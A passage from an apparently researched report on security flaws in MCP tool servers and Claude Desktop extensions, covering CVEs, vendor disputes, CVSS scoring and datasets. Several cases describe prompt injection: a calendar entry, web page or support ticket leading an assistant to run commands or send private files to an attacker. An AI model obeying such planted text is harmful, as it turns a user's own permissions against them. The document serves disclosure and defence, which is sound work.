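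One git server fits their description. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Cyanheads/Git-Mcp-Server package* covers an unrelated git project whose tools inserted the caller's values into a command string and passed it to a shell. The two git servers thus had different flaws, and the standard fix for one would have left the other vulnerable.

### Plain command injection in small tools

Shell injection in tool servers is common and seldom controversial. The server ios-simulator-mcp lets an assistant operate a simulated iPhone. Its ui_tap tool takes a device identifier, two screen coordinates and a duration, and inserted them all into a shell command. A coordinate should only be a number, but the server accepted shell characters there and the shell acted on them. *CVE-2025-52573* (2025), from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, dates the CVE entry to June 26, 2025. Version 1.3.3 of the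 server contains the fix.

Unlike the git advisories, the description reproduced in Debian's *CVE-2025-52573* explains how an attacker could reach the flaw. It calls the arguments "LLM exposed user input" and says an attacker may use prompt injection to trick the model into supplying the harmful values. It still attributes the flaw to the server's unsafe use of a shell.

NVD's *CVE-2025-54994* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes the same mistake in create-mcp-server-stdio, a small starter server that developers copy and extend. Its sample tool reports which program is using a given network port, and it passed the caller's value to a shell. The maintainer fixed this in version 0.0.13, but the fix does not reach servers already built from older versions.

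GitHub, the CNA for both records, scored the port tool's flaw 9.3 and the git_diff flaw 6.3. Some of that gap is reasonable, since a shell lets an attacker do far more than overwrite a file. But GitHub also assumed that the git_diff attack needs a user's unwitting participation and that the port attack doesn't. The starter kit's server communicates only with the application that launched it. An outsider would normally reach either server through a model that someone is using, so it is hard to see why the two assumptions differ.

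### Servers closer to general execution

aws-mcp-server, described earlier, offered a tool that ran commands for Amazon's cloud services. Amazon's program has a great many functions, so the tool was broad, but its code did set limits. Snyk Labs found that it checked whether a command began with the program's name and whether it called certain critical services directly. The maintainer's first repair, two days after the report, was incomplete. Snyk Labs pointed out the remaining vulnerable code and the maintainer fixed that as well.

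CVE-2025-5277 covers only the escape from Amazon's program to other commands on the computer. An attacker could still do harm using only Amazon's program. If the developer's account had permission to delete stored data, the attacker could plant text telling the model to issue an ordinary deletion command, and the server would run it. The patch doesn't prevent this, because deleting data on request is part of the tool's purpose.

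In the same investigation, Snyk Labs examined markdownify-mcp, which converts files and web pages into a simple text format. One of its tools accepted the path of any file on the computer. The researchers gave an agent this server and another that fetches web pages, then asked it to read a page containing hidden text. The model followed the hidden text, converted a private file and sent its contents to the attacker's address. CVE-2025-5273 covers the tool's lack of any restriction on which files it reads. The tool had never promised to keep to a particular folder, and converting the file that the caller names is a fair description of its job. The maintainer nevertheless accepted corrections written by Snyk Labs a day after receiving the report, so an explicit promise is evidently not always necessary for a report to be accepted either.

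ReadingPlus.AI's data-science server, mcp-server-data-exploration, is the hardest of these cases. One of its two tools loads a table of data, and the other, run_script, executes Python. GCVE's *CVE-2025-63603* (2025), a public vulnerability listing, describes run_script as command injection. According to the listing, the server failed to restrict Python's built-in functions, including those that open files and load other code, so a malicious script could take over the machine.

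It is doubtful that the server had promised any such restriction. The source code in Glama's *run_script*, a page in a directory of tool servers, gives some support to the idea that it had, because the function that ran the script was named safe_eval and supplied it with a short list of data-analysis libraries. But a programmer might supply those libraries merely for convenience. The tool's description included instructions to the model not to overwrite the original data or draw charts, but no rule about files or other programs. In July 2025, four months before the CVE entry appeared, another directory's listing, Nacos' *Data Exploration*, carried the warning "Will execute arbitrary Python code on your machine".

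Removing the built-in functions would not have made the tool safe. The data-analysis libraries can read and write files without them, and the repeated patches to LangChain's PALChain showed how hard it is to confine Python by forbidding parts of it. Effectively limiting what the script could do would have required running it in an isolated environment.

The record also doesn't make clear who the attacker is. According to GCVE, an attacker exploits the flaw by submitting a malicious script to run_script, with no authentication. But anyone entitled to call the tool is already entitled to run scripts, so they gain nothing, as PostgreSQL argued about its administrators. The attack makes sense if text from an outsider influences the script, but the description doesn't mention prompt injection. MITRE assigned the identifier itself, and the record's only reference is an issue on the project's GitHub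 page. It lists no corrected version or maintainer response. The report was accepted in the sense that it received an identifier, which is weaker evidence than an advisory from the maintainer.

Few tools state a limit. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, collected the descriptions of 1,856 tools from 100 popular servers. About 65% gave only the tool's basic function. Another 28% added working constraints, such as what input the tool needs, and 7% included a security restriction or a warning about misuse. So in most disputes, the parties have to infer the limit from the tool's name, purpose or code.

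### The archived SQLite server and the bounty policy

In June 2025, Trend Micro, another security company, reported a flaw in a second Anthropic reference server. The server connected models to SQLite, a small database engine. Its main stated limit was the separation between one tool for reading the database and others for changing it. Trend Micro found that the server put unchecked text into database commands, which allowed SQL injection. In Trend Micro's example, an attacker files a support ticket that plants an instruction in the database. An assistant later reads the instruction as an ordinary record and obeys it, using whatever other tools it has.

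The model wrote whole database queries for this server, so "injection" is a less natural description here than it is for a web form. Anthropic refused the report for a different reason, which was that it no longer maintained the software. It had archived the server's code in May, treated the report as out of scope and planned no fix. Other developers had by then copied the code more than 5,000 times, and the decision did nothing to fix those copies. This is the only case in this section that ended in refusal.

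People who report vulnerabilities in Anthropic's reference servers are also not paid. The repository's security policy exists in several undated versions. The shortest, Anthropic's *Security Policy*, thanks researchers and directs them to HackerOne. A longer Anthropic version adds that the servers are educational examples not suited to production use, and that bounties apply only to the MCP SDKs, the libraries for building servers. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* declares the repository "not eligible for security vulnerability reporting". The Model Context Protocol project's general security page likewise counts injection bugs as vulnerabilities when they come from flaws in the specification or the official SDKs.

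One argument for this policy is that a company that pays for every flaw in its sample code will receive many reports about code it never meant anyone to rely on. But people did rely on it, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s official Git MCP server hit by chained flaws* (2026) described the git server as a demonstration of how to expose repositories safely. Developers who follow an example that leaves a path unchecked are likely to do the same. Despite the policy, the CVE catalogue includes flaws in these servers, such as those in the git server. A finder turned away under the strictest version of the policy could also argue that this version amounts to an advance refusal under the CVE rules, which would let another organisation take up the case.

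### What the two datasets count

Two research teams have tried to count vulnerabilities in MCP software. One team, He and colleagues, searched the CVE catalogue for records from January 2025 to February 2026 that mentioned MCP and found 119. Removing duplicates and withdrawn or unpublished entries left 108. They then discarded 72 in which MCP stood for something else, 8 that mentioned the protocol only in passing and 4 that were incomplete or unconfirmed. Of the remaining 24, they classed 7 as command injection, 5 as path traversal (reaching files outside a permitted folder) and 4 as remote code execution.

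Those seven provide little evidence about tool servers, because the team labels only two of them as being in servers, and one of the two is CVE-2025-68144. The other five are in client applications or SDKs. The team wrote that it had kept every known high-severity case from public advisories, but the list also omits the iOS simulator, port-lookup, AWS and data-science entries, all from 2025, so the figure of 24 is best read as a minimum.

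Shi and colleagues made a similar search in February 2026 and got 116 entries. They kept 35, all on open-source MCP servers, whereas He and colleagues had kept 11 about servers. The two searches started with similar numbers of entries, so most of that difference must come from how each team judged relevance. Shi and colleagues then searched the GitHub pages of their 100 servers for reports that mentioned security. They found 147 and judged 18 of them to be valid vulnerabilities that the CVE entries did not cover.

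The researchers found 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers, of which 27 (51%) were command injection. Forty of the 53 took effect when a model called a tool, and the other 13 when the server registered its tools with the application. Because the model chooses the arguments in a tool call, the count of 40 supports the researchers' view that these arguments are now an important route for attacks, but it does not show that planted text caused 40 real attacks.

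The same team wrote 792 malicious prompts, based on the vulnerabilities they had collected, to measure how readily GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would pass on a harmful value. With no defence, the attack succeeded at least once in 64% of cases. Adding a specific warning to each tool's description cut this to 9%, and having the model also reconsider each call cut it to 0.13%. However, the attacker in these tests controlled the user's prompt, whereas in the git and AWS attacks the user was a victim whose assistant had read a stranger's file.

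Shi and colleagues found repairs for 41 of the 53 vulnerabilities. In 36 of them, the maintainers rewrote the unsafe code or added checks on the input. They removed the feature in 3, as Anthropic did with git_init, and isolated it in 2. Four of the repaired servers remained exploitable. The fix to markdownify-mcp's web-page tool blocked private network addresses, but a commenter pointed out that the check was minimal and had inherited known bypasses.

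Neither dataset can show how often makers refuse reports. A CVE record is created only after someone decides that a vulnerability exists, and a report that a maker closes in private usually leaves no record to count. The second dataset is slightly broader, because the researchers judged the 18 GitHub issues themselves and maintainers had not fixed 12 of the 53 vulnerabilities, but it still includes only problems that someone had made public. If Cyata had stopped when its first report was marked "informative", two of the three git flaws would probably have had no CVE entry for either team to find.

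## Claude Desktop Extensions: a calendar entry that leads to a command

On February 9, 2026, the browser security company LayerX published an attack on Claude Desktop, Anthropic's application for personal computers. An entry in the user's calendar led the assistant to download code and run it. Nearly all the accepted reports about tool servers involved a mistake in the server's code, but in this attack every piece of software worked as designed. Anthropic declined to change anything. In August 2025, it had finished fixing three of its own extensions for the same application after Koi Security reported an attack with much the same consequences.

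### From the calendar to the terminal

A desktop extension is a tool server packaged as a single file, which a user can install in Claude Desktop with one click. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* compares these extensions, which have no sandbox, with Chrome extensions, which run in one that keeps them away from the rest of the computer. LayerX says desktop extensions have "full system privileges", which is a little too strong, because Anthropic documents that they run with the user's own permissions, as local tool servers usually do.

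LayerX used a Google Calendar connector and Desktop Commander, a general execution tool from an independent developer. The extension's entry in Anthropic's directory, *Desktop Commander*, advertises "full terminal control".

The researchers created a calendar entry titled "Task Management", with instructions to copy a code project from an online repository and then run its build file, which contains whatever commands its author chose. They asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it for me". Claude read the entry, treated its text as the task and used Desktop Commander to carry out both steps. LayerX's account starts with the entry already in the calendar, but an outsider could presumably add one by sending an invitation.

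LayerX stressed that it had used no hidden text or clever wording. That makes the attack look easy, but it also makes Claude's behaviour easier to defend. If the user had written the entry as a reminder, running the build file would have been a sensible way to handle it. It was an attack because someone else had written the entry, and, as with run_command, the command itself did not show that.

LayerX therefore blamed Claude's ability to pass data from a low-risk connector to a high-risk one. It argued that calendar data should never reach a program that runs commands unless the user has given informed consent at least once. Anthropic replied, in effect, that the user had already given that consent.

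### What the user had to install, allow and type

The attack works only if the user has connected a calendar, installed Desktop Commander and asked Claude to act on the calendar's contents. In Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, an Anthropic spokesperson says the user must also have granted permission to run the tools "without prompts".

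LayerX reported that no confirmation prompt appeared, and its write-up does not mention a permission setting. The two accounts could both be true if the testers had already set Claude Desktop to always allow Desktop Commander's tools. Claude Desktop normally seems to ask first, since the Model Context Protocol guide to connecting a file server says Claude will request approval before any file operation.

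Someone who clicks "Always allow" for a command runner is probably consenting to commands that follow from their own requests. The permission also covers commands that follow from a stranger's calendar invitation, which the user may never have considered.

LayerX called the attack "zero-click". Security researchers normally use that term for an attack that needs no action by the victim, such as a message that takes over a phone when it arrives. The calendar entry does nothing until the user asks Claude to deal with it, so the term fits only in the sense that the user doesn't open a malicious link or approve the command at the time.

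The user's wording may also matter. LayerX observed that small changes in phrasing can significantly alter what a model does. A request only to list the day's meetings, without acting on them, might well have been harmless. LayerX described the attack as reliable but did not say how many attempts it made or which Claude model it tested.

### Anthropic's reply and the arguments over it

Anthropic told LayerX that the problem "falls outside our current threat model". The company described Claude Desktop's support for MCP as a local development tool whose users choose which servers to run and what permissions to grant. In CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026), spokesperson Jennifer Martinez said "the security boundary is defined by the user's configuration choices" and by the computer's existing controls. She added that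 all language models are susceptible to prompt injection and that Anthropic was working on it. Anthropic took a similar position on the command that launches an MCP server.

According to The Decoder's *AI agents face an uncomfortable truth*, LayerX's researchers attributed the refusal to Anthropic's view that the behaviour was consistent with a design that favours autonomy and cooperation between extensions. In its public statements, Anthropic instead based the refusal on the user's choices.

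"Local development tool" is an odd description of this product. In its launch announcement, *Desktop Extensions*, Anthropic promised to make local servers "accessible to everyone—not just developers". It said users could install extensions from a curated directory without "vetting code", and that its team reviewed submissions for quality and security. After LayerX's report, Anthropic advised users to be as careful with MCP servers as with any third-party software. That advice is hard to follow for people who had never needed developer tools before.

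On the other hand, reviewing Desktop Commander would not have prevented the attack, because its code was not at fault and its description made clear what it could do.

CSO Online found security practitioners on both sides. Roy Ben Alta, chief executive of the AI company Oakie.ai, said that nobody can "fix" an agent's ability to chain actions together because that is its purpose. He wanted companies to control which extensions they deploy. Steven Eric Fisher, formerly a director of cybersecurity at Walmart, also saw a design problem rather than a technical flaw. He argued that Anthropic could produce only a piecemeal system of permissions until the industry agreed on a standard.

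Frank Dickson of the research firm IDC rejected the idea that such attacks are unavoidable with autonomous agents. He attributed this one to a young software company moving into an area it did not understand. Rock Lambros, chief executive of the security firm RockCyber, more specifically criticized Anthropic for releasing Desktop Extensions without the sandboxing it had already built for Claude Code, its programming agent. This is the best argument against Anthropic in this case, because it shows that the company knew how to limit the damage from a bad command. Anthropic does document a sandbox for Claude Code's commands, although the user has to turn it on. Lambros also blamed the lack of a confirmation step, which is less convincing if the user had switched that step off.

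LayerX's Roy Paz said that Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet behaved better in his tests, asking permission before going beyond the user's explicit instruction. His colleague Eyal Arazi pointed out that most competing agents run inside a browser, which shields the operating system from them. That is a real advantage, but it makes the comparison uneven, because a browser agent that asks before acting might behave differently with access to a terminal.

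Both sides accepted that Claude Desktop's permissions could be better, and Ben Alta, who largely defended Anthropic, thought the company should improve them. Udo Schneider of Trend Micro told The Decoder that, as a rule of thumb, an agent should combine at most two of four capabilities: external communication, access to sensitive data, processing of untrusted content and long-term storage. LayerX's set-up had at least three, because it processed untrusted calendar entries and Desktop Commander could read private files and reach the internet. Schneider did not object to people taking that risk deliberately, but complained that they often take it without thinking.

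### Scoring harm that comes from a combination

LayerX rated the attack 10.0, the highest severity score in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). FIRST, an association of security response teams, maintains the system. A scorer answers set questions about how an attack works and what damage it does, and a formula turns the answers into a number. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Paz assigned the score himself, using CVSS versions 3.0 and 4.0. LayerX did not publish the answers used to calculate it.

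In both versions, only attacks that need no participation from the user can score 10.0. Under version 3.0, an attack with the worst answer to every other question scores 9.6 if the user has to do something. Paz must therefore have decided that typing the request did not count as participation.

The security company Geordie answered the questions differently and arrived at a score of 7.7. Its *Technical Advisory* (2026) agrees that an attacker could do serious damage to the user's computer, but it counts the user's request as "passive" interaction, a category for people who take part in an attack without meaning to. It also records that the attack needs particular conditions on the target. Tenable's *CVSSv4 Is Coming* explains that version 4 has a separate question for such conditions, and gives the example of an application that is exploitable only after someone enables a certain protocol.

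The user's permission settings are harder to judge. FIRST's *User Guide* for version 3.1 of the system instructs scorers to assume whatever configuration the attack requires, provided it is reasonable. A configuration is unreasonable if someone has deliberately made the target vulnerable, for instance "by disabling security features", or if it goes against the maker's documented guidance. Having a calendar and a command runner in the same assistant is surely reasonable, since Anthropic offers both in one directory. Turning off approval for the command runner disables a security feature, but Anthropic provides the option, and people who use an agent to save time have an obvious reason to choose it.

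CVSS works best when one product contains the flaw. A calendar connector that returns the text of an entry does no damage by itself. Desktop Commander runs commands for anyone allowed to call it, so calling it gives the caller no new power. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) has a section on vulnerability chaining, where an attacker exploits several vulnerabilities in turn, but neither tool here has a vulnerability to chain. The scorer can only score the whole setup, and the result depends on how common they believe that setup to be.

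Geordie rated the issue "medium" overall, despite a CVSS score of 7.7, which is in the "high" range. It combined that score with a 4.0 from AIVSS, a supplementary scoring scheme for AI systems. AIVSS is meant to capture the risks of agents, yet it lowered the rating of an attack that depends on one. Two of Geordie's other reasons are also weak. It argued that the attack was not new, which makes no difference to the victim, and that people who set up the same tools by hand face the same risk, which means that more people are exposed. Its remaining reason, that the attack needs several conditions to be met at once, is sound. Michael Bell, chief executive of Suzu Labs, made the same point in Expert Insights' *Claude Desktop Extensions Expose Over 10,000 Users To RCE Vulnerability* (2026), saying that the 10.0 score "needs context" because Claude Desktop alone is not enough for the attack to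 work.

LayerX did not explain how it arrived at its other two figures, more than 10,000 active users and 50 extensions. The attack needs one tool that reads outside material and another that can run commands. Desktop Commander is the only command runner LayerX named, and it is unlikely that all 50 extensions can run commands, so the figures may describe the whole directory and its users. Nobody has published the number of people at risk, meaning those who had both kinds of tool and had turned off approval for the one that runs commands.

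### No CVE, and few changes since

BeyondMachines' *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerability Exposes Users to Zero-Click RCE* noted that the issue had no CVE identifier, and it appears not to have received one by December 2026. Because the attack was public, someone could have asked a Root to decide under the CVE rules after Anthropic's refusal.

The outcome would have been uncertain. VulnCheck assigned an identifier for Vibe-Trading, which is a partial precedent, but that agent had no approval step. Claude Desktop had one, which Anthropic says the user had turned off. The CVE rules on changed defaults favour Anthropic here.

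Desktop Commander already had two CVE identifiers, which VulDB assigned in October 2025. NVD's *CVE-2025-11490 Detail* describes a way to get past the tool's list of forbidden commands by writing out a program's full path. NVD's *CVE-2025-11489 Detail* describes a way around its limits on which folders it could open. VulDB scored them 5.3 and 2.0, respectively. The maintainer replied that the restrictions were "guardrails" to keep a model close to what the user wanted, not "hardened security boundaries". Desktop Commander's security policy lists both weaknesses and recommends running the tool inside Docker, which isolates it from the rest of the computer.

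So CVE entries exist for two gaps in restrictions that the maintainer never presented as secure, but not for a calendar invitation that can take over the computer. Closing both gaps would not have stopped LayerX's attack, which used ordinary commands for downloading and building software.

Anthropic still listed Desktop Commander in October 2026. Anthropic's user guide, *Use connectors to extend Claude's capabilities*, describes three settings for a connector's tools: always allow, needs approval and blocked. The owner of a company account can impose these settings on everyone in the organisation and can also restrict staff to a list of approved extensions, though that list is off by default. These controls help a careful administrator, but none depends on where a command came from. A tool set to "always allow" has the same permission whether the model has just read the user's notes or a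 stranger's invitation.

Anthropic's December 2026 documentation also advises people to click "Always allow" only for servers they trust. The advice appears under remote connectors, not desktop extensions, and it would not have helped here. A user could trust Desktop Commander completely and still lose control of the computer, because the untrustworthy text was in the calendar.

### Koi Security's report on three of Anthropic's own extensions

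Koi Security had found a more familiar kind of flaw in Claude Desktop the year before. Its *PromptJacking* covers three of Anthropic's own extensions, which connected Claude to Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes and had more than 350,000 downloads in total. All three inserted values from the model into AppleScript, a language that controls Mac applications and can also run shell commands.

The Chrome extension, for example, opened a web page by building a short AppleScript with the page's address between quotation marks. It did not check whether the address itself contained a quotation mark. If the address contained one, the quoted text ended early and AppleScript interpreted the rest of the address as code. This is the same flaw as in the show_changes tool, but with a different interpreter.

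In Koi's example, someone asks Claude where to play paddle in Brooklyn. Claude searches the web and reads an attacker's page containing an instruction to open a specially written address in Chrome. Claude passes the address to the extension, and the attacker's command runs. Koi's proofs of concept did no more than create a small file.

Koi reported the flaws through HackerOne on July 3, 2025. Anthropic began partial fixes that month and released complete ones on August 28, in version 0.1.9. The extensions now escape the values the model supplies, so AppleScript treats special characters in them as ordinary text. Koi confirmed the fixes in September. It published its findings on November 5, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerable to Web-Based Prompt Injection*. Koi wrote that Anthropic had confirmed a severity of 8.9, the top of the "high" range. Koi listed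 no CVE identifier, so the flaws may not have been added to the CVE catalogue even though Anthropic accepted the report.

Koi's attack was arguably more serious than LayerX's, despite its lower score. It needed only one extension from Anthropic and an ordinary question, whereas LayerX's needed a separate command runner and a request to act. The scores are a poor basis for comparing the attacks because Anthropic agreed to Koi's 8.9 but did not agree to LayerX's 10.0.

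In both cases a stranger's text steered the model, and a command then ran with the user's permissions. The main difference, as with show_changes and run_command, was what the user had agreed to. Koi's example used an extension that opens web pages, while LayerX's used one that runs commands. Koi also identified a specific mistake, which Anthropic corrected without removing any of the extensions' functions. Paz estimated that fixing LayerX's problem would take weeks and require a full redesign.

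Anthropic had also written the extensions in Koi's report, while an outside developer wrote Desktop Commander. That might partly explain why the company accepted responsibility in one case and not the other. But Claude Desktop, which connected the calendar to the terminal, is Anthropic's own product.

Anthropic's fixes did not make Claude harder to deceive. A malicious page might still persuade it to open an address the attacker chose, although the address could no longer contain a working command. If the user also had Desktop Commander with approvals turned off, the page could get Claude to run the command there, without going through Chrome. The fixes therefore give little protection to the people in LayerX's scenario.

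Anthropic has fixed Claude Desktop itself when an attack bypassed the user's consent. Oasis Security's *PromptFiction* describes a link that opened the application and submitted a prompt the user had neither written nor agreed to send. Oasis acknowledged that the assistant had worked as designed by following the prompt. Anthropic nevertheless changed the application so that a prompt from such a link is not submitted until the user reads it and presses send.

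## The command that starts an MCP server: OX Security and Anthropic

To start a local MCP server, an application runs whatever program its configuration names. On April 15, 2026, OX Security, an application security company, published research calling this a critical vulnerability at the core of MCP. Anthropic had already told OX that the behaviour was expected. Twelve products that pass commands to this mechanism nevertheless have their own CVE identifiers.

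### From a configuration entry to a running program

Applications usually list local servers in a configuration file. Each entry names a program and its arguments, such as the Python interpreter and a file of server code. The application passes both to an MCP SDK, which starts the program and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output, the text channels that a program has by default. This is called the stdio transport.

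The official Python SDK's reference page, Model Context Protocol's *stdio*, describes the command setting as "The executable to run to start the server." The equivalent page for the TypeScript SDK, Model Context Protocol's *client/stdio*, has the same wording. Neither SDK checks that the program is an MCP server. If it isn't, the exchange of messages fails and the application gets an error, but the program has already run.

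OX treated this order of events as part of the flaw. *Ox Security Report*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, called it "Execute first, validate second." But an SDK cannot exchange messages with a program that isn't running, so any earlier check would have to compare the command with a list of approved ones.

The command and its arguments are launch configuration, not tool-call arguments, and the model normally doesn't help choose them. An attacker therefore needs a way to write a configuration entry. In several of the products OX examined, an attacker could do this through a form on a web page.

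An attacker can use a coding assistant's own model to change the MCP configuration. The configuration is a file and the assistant has a tool for editing files, so planted text can lead the model to add an entry through an ordinary tool call whose argument is the file's new contents. If the application then starts the server named in the entry, the file edit has caused a command to run. This matters most to a user who lets the assistant edit files freely but wants to approve each command. The entry also stays in the file, so the attacker's program may run again the next time the application starts.

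### Whether the SDK uses a shell

According to CSO Online's *RCE by design*, the researchers objected to letting users' text "flow directly into a shell execution environment". The TypeScript SDK does not do this. Cantina, another security company, reproduced the relevant code, which starts the program with the shell option set to false, and a copy in Glama's *Codebase MCP* has the same setting. The Python SDK also passes the program and its arguments as separate values.

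The SDKs thus already follow the usual advice for preventing shell injection, the flaw in the earlier show_changes example. That advice does not help here, because an attacker who can choose the program can choose a shell. Escaping special characters would not help either.

OX calls the problem command injection, but this setting, like run_command, is meant to receive an entire command. MITRE's alternative label for such features, an authorization problem, fits better because each vulnerable product let the wrong person fill in the setting.

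The Python SDK does have one modest safeguard. By default, it passes only a short list of environment variables to a new server, so the server does not automatically receive every password or key that the application keeps in its environment.

### January to April 2026

The research began with GPT Researcher, an open-source agent that lets users set up their own tool servers. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that any operating system command entered in this feature would run. The researchers first suspected langchain-mcp-adapters, the LangChain library that connects GPT Researcher to MCP, then traced the behaviour to Anthropic's code.

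OX contacted Anthropic on January 7, 2026, according to flyingpenguin, whose author promotes a rival way of running agents securely. Anthropic replied that the reported behavior was "an explicit part of how stdio MCP servers work" and that it considered the design "a secure default". It later updated its security policy to recommend caution with stdio adapters, but did not change the code.

OX was also reporting the problem to the makers of individual products. It wrote to the maintainers of LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, on January 11. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes repeated attempts to reach them before they acknowledged the report on March 18. March 31 notes from a meeting of MCP's maintainers read "STDIO = arbitrary local binary execution." Cantina, which quoted the notes, took them as a clear statement of the trust model.

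OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* says OX repeatedly recommended changes to the SDKs and told Anthropic it intended to publish. Anthropic did not object, and the research came out on April 15.

### OX's four proposals

OX mainly argued that Anthropic was better placed than developers to prevent the damage. "Developers are not security engineers," its researchers said, as quoted by ITPro. They thought it unrealistic to expect tens of thousands of developers to discover the danger and guard against it separately, when Anthropic could change a handful of SDKs. This is a good argument for a safer SDK even if the existing one has no vulnerability. OX overstated the benefit when it said a change would instantly protect every downstream product, because each product would still have to adopt the new version.

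The company made four proposals, which flyingpenguin lists. The most thorough was to start only servers described in a manifest, a file that declares in advance what may run. This would stop attackers from running whatever command they chose, unless they could also write the manifest. In a coding assistant, the manifest would need better protection than the configuration file has now. Developers who write servers for their own use would also have to write a manifest for each one.

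The second proposal was an allowlist. CSO Online reports that OX wanted the SDKs to block shells, the file-deletion command and other high-risk programs by default. Some of OX's findings count against this. Flowise and Upsonic, two products for building agents, permitted only a few programs, and the researchers got past both lists. An SDK could hardly exclude Python, which OX used in its example of a legitimate server, yet Python will run any code it receives. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* summarised the technical objection that sanitising the command would "either break the transport or move the payload one layer down."

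OX also suggested a setting that developers would have to switch on before the SDK ran commands containing values supplied at run time. LangChain's CVE-2024-38459, which concerned the lack of an opt-in step, is a precedent. But an SDK receives the same text whether a developer wrote the command or a stranger typed it into a form. The sample code in OX Security's technical account sets the option to true even for a command that the developer has fixed. If every stdio server needed the option, developers would probably copy it from the documentation without thinking. Still, some would notice the warning in its name, and adding it would take the least work of the changes.

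The fourth proposal was that marketplaces distributing servers should require manifests signed by verified developers. OX had submitted a proof-of-concept malicious server to 11 marketplaces, and nine accepted it. That is a serious weakness, but it affects users who choose to install a program that turns out to be malicious. Signing would not protect a web product that lets strangers enter a command.

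Anthropic declined all four. Jake Moore of the security company ESET told ITPro that the refusal suggested the problem "isn't easily fixable without breaking functionality". He found that more worrying than the missing patch.

### The makers' replies

Anthropic's position is known mostly through OX. VentureBeat noted that Anthropic had issued no public statement and did not answer a request for comment. VentureBeat considered "expected" the only word Anthropic had put on the record.

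In a second statement, which OX passed on and ITPro printed, Anthropic gave a different reason for calling the report invalid. It said the attack needs "explicit user permission for the file change". That argument fits Claude Code, which requests permission before editing a configuration file, but not the SDK, which doesn't request permission. It therefore doesn't address the risk to a web product that accepts commands from strangers.

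LangChain replied that application authors must "validate and sanitize inputs from untrusted sources". FastMCP, a framework for building MCP software, said the transport "spawns a subprocess by design", as the specification provides. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* also lists Amazon, NVIDIA and the browser-use project among those that rejected reports about software at this level. LangChain and FastMCP pass the setting to Anthropic's code unchanged, so if Anthropic's defence is sound, theirs is too. This is a simpler explanation for the similar answers than Flyingpenguin's, which was shallow threat modelling.

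Microsoft is involved in the dispute mainly through GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant from its subsidiary GitHub. OX lists its Copilot report among those rejected and says that such assistants ask the user before changing the configuration. Microsoft's agent-framework also depends on Anthropic's implementation, as CSO Online reports, but is not on OX's list.

Some makers gave a third reason, that the command runs inside a sandbox and cannot reach other users' data. OX conceded this but replied that an attacker could still mine cryptocurrency or route traffic through the service. Those are real harms, but for a product that gives each customer a sandbox to run code in, they look more like abuse of the service than a break-in.

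### Counting the exposed servers

OX Security's headline figures vary widely in reliability. The most solid is the six live commercial platforms on which OX executed commands. The next most solid is the "7,000+" publicly accessible servers, or 7,374 in flyingpenguin's account, counted using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. A Shodan search shows that a server is reachable and seems to run a given product, but not that an attack on it would succeed.

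OX estimated that there were "up to 200,000 vulnerable instances" but did not show in its announcement how it reached that number. VentureBeat's headline dropped the "up to", and its article described OX as worried about "200,000 developers" rather than servers.

The figure of more than 150 million downloads appears to be the sum for three packages. Flyingpenguin gives 73 million for Anthropic's Python SDK, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP, a total of 152 million. Installing FastMCP also downloads the SDK, so one installation can count twice. The counts also include repeated automatic downloads, and many programs that use these packages only start a server their developer chose. The total shows how widely people use MCP, but it is a poor measure of how many programs a stranger could attack.

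### Who could supply the command

The table groups the products by who could supply the command, according to OX. "Reported" means that OX had notified the maker and listed no fix.

| Source of the command | Product | Identifier | Status given by OX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web user without a login | LangFlow | None assigned | All versions affected |
| Web user without a login | GPT Researcher | CVE-2025-65720 | Reported |
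| Web user without a login | Agent Zero | CVE-2026-30624 | Reported |
| Web user without a login | Fay | CVE-2026-30618 | Reported |
| Web user without a login | Langchain-Chatchat | CVE-2026-30617 | Reported |
| Web user without a login | Jaaz | CVE-2026-30616 | Reported |
| Web user without a login | DocsGPT | CVE-2026-26015 | Patched |
| Web user without a login | Flowise | CVE-2026-40933 | No status given |
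| Web user without a login | Upsonic | CVE-2026-30625 | Warning added |
| Logged-in user | LiteLLM | CVE-2026-30623 | Patched |
| Logged-in user | LangBot | CVE-2026-54449 | Affected up to 4.10.0 |
| Logged-in user | Bisheng | CVE-2026-33224 | Patched |
| Logged-in user | Letta | None assigned | Hosted service patched |
| Injected text | Windsurf | CVE-2026-30615 | Reported |

The summary table in OX Security's announcement lists Jaaz and Bisheng under the same number, CVE-2026-33224. The company's longer advisory lists Jaaz as CVE-2026-30616, which fits the sequence of neighbouring numbers, so the duplicate in the table is almost certainly a copying error.

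A product described as "patched" may still lack a corrected release. OX Security's advisory says that DocsGPT had repaired its own website, but lists version 0.15.0, then the latest, as affected. It still lists all versions of Bisheng as affected. People who run their own copies should check for a corrected release before relying on OX's table.

#### Web users

LangFlow gives a session token to anyone who requests one, and a visitor can use the token to submit a new server entry containing any command. OX Security found 915 copies on the public internet, although LangFlow's makers designed it for local use. Their operators, like those of exposed Ray clusters, had put an unprotected service where strangers could reach it.

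GPT Researcher was also vulnerable when it ran only on someone's own computer. A malicious web page could use the visitor's browser to send the configuration to GPT Researcher, much as in the Ray flaw that Ray's maintainers accepted.

DocsGPT's web page offered only servers reached over a network, but the software behind it still accepted stdio entries. An attacker could submit a permitted entry, capture the request and change its type to stdio. OX's table labels this "MITM" (man-in-the-middle), a term for attacks on other people's traffic, but here attackers alter only their own requests. Letta had the same flaw. Neither maker could easily argue that it meant customers to run commands this way, and both repaired their hosted services.

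OX's categories are not always consistent. Its advisory puts Letta under a heading for unauthenticated attacks, while its technical account describes a logged-in user.

#### Getting past an allowlist

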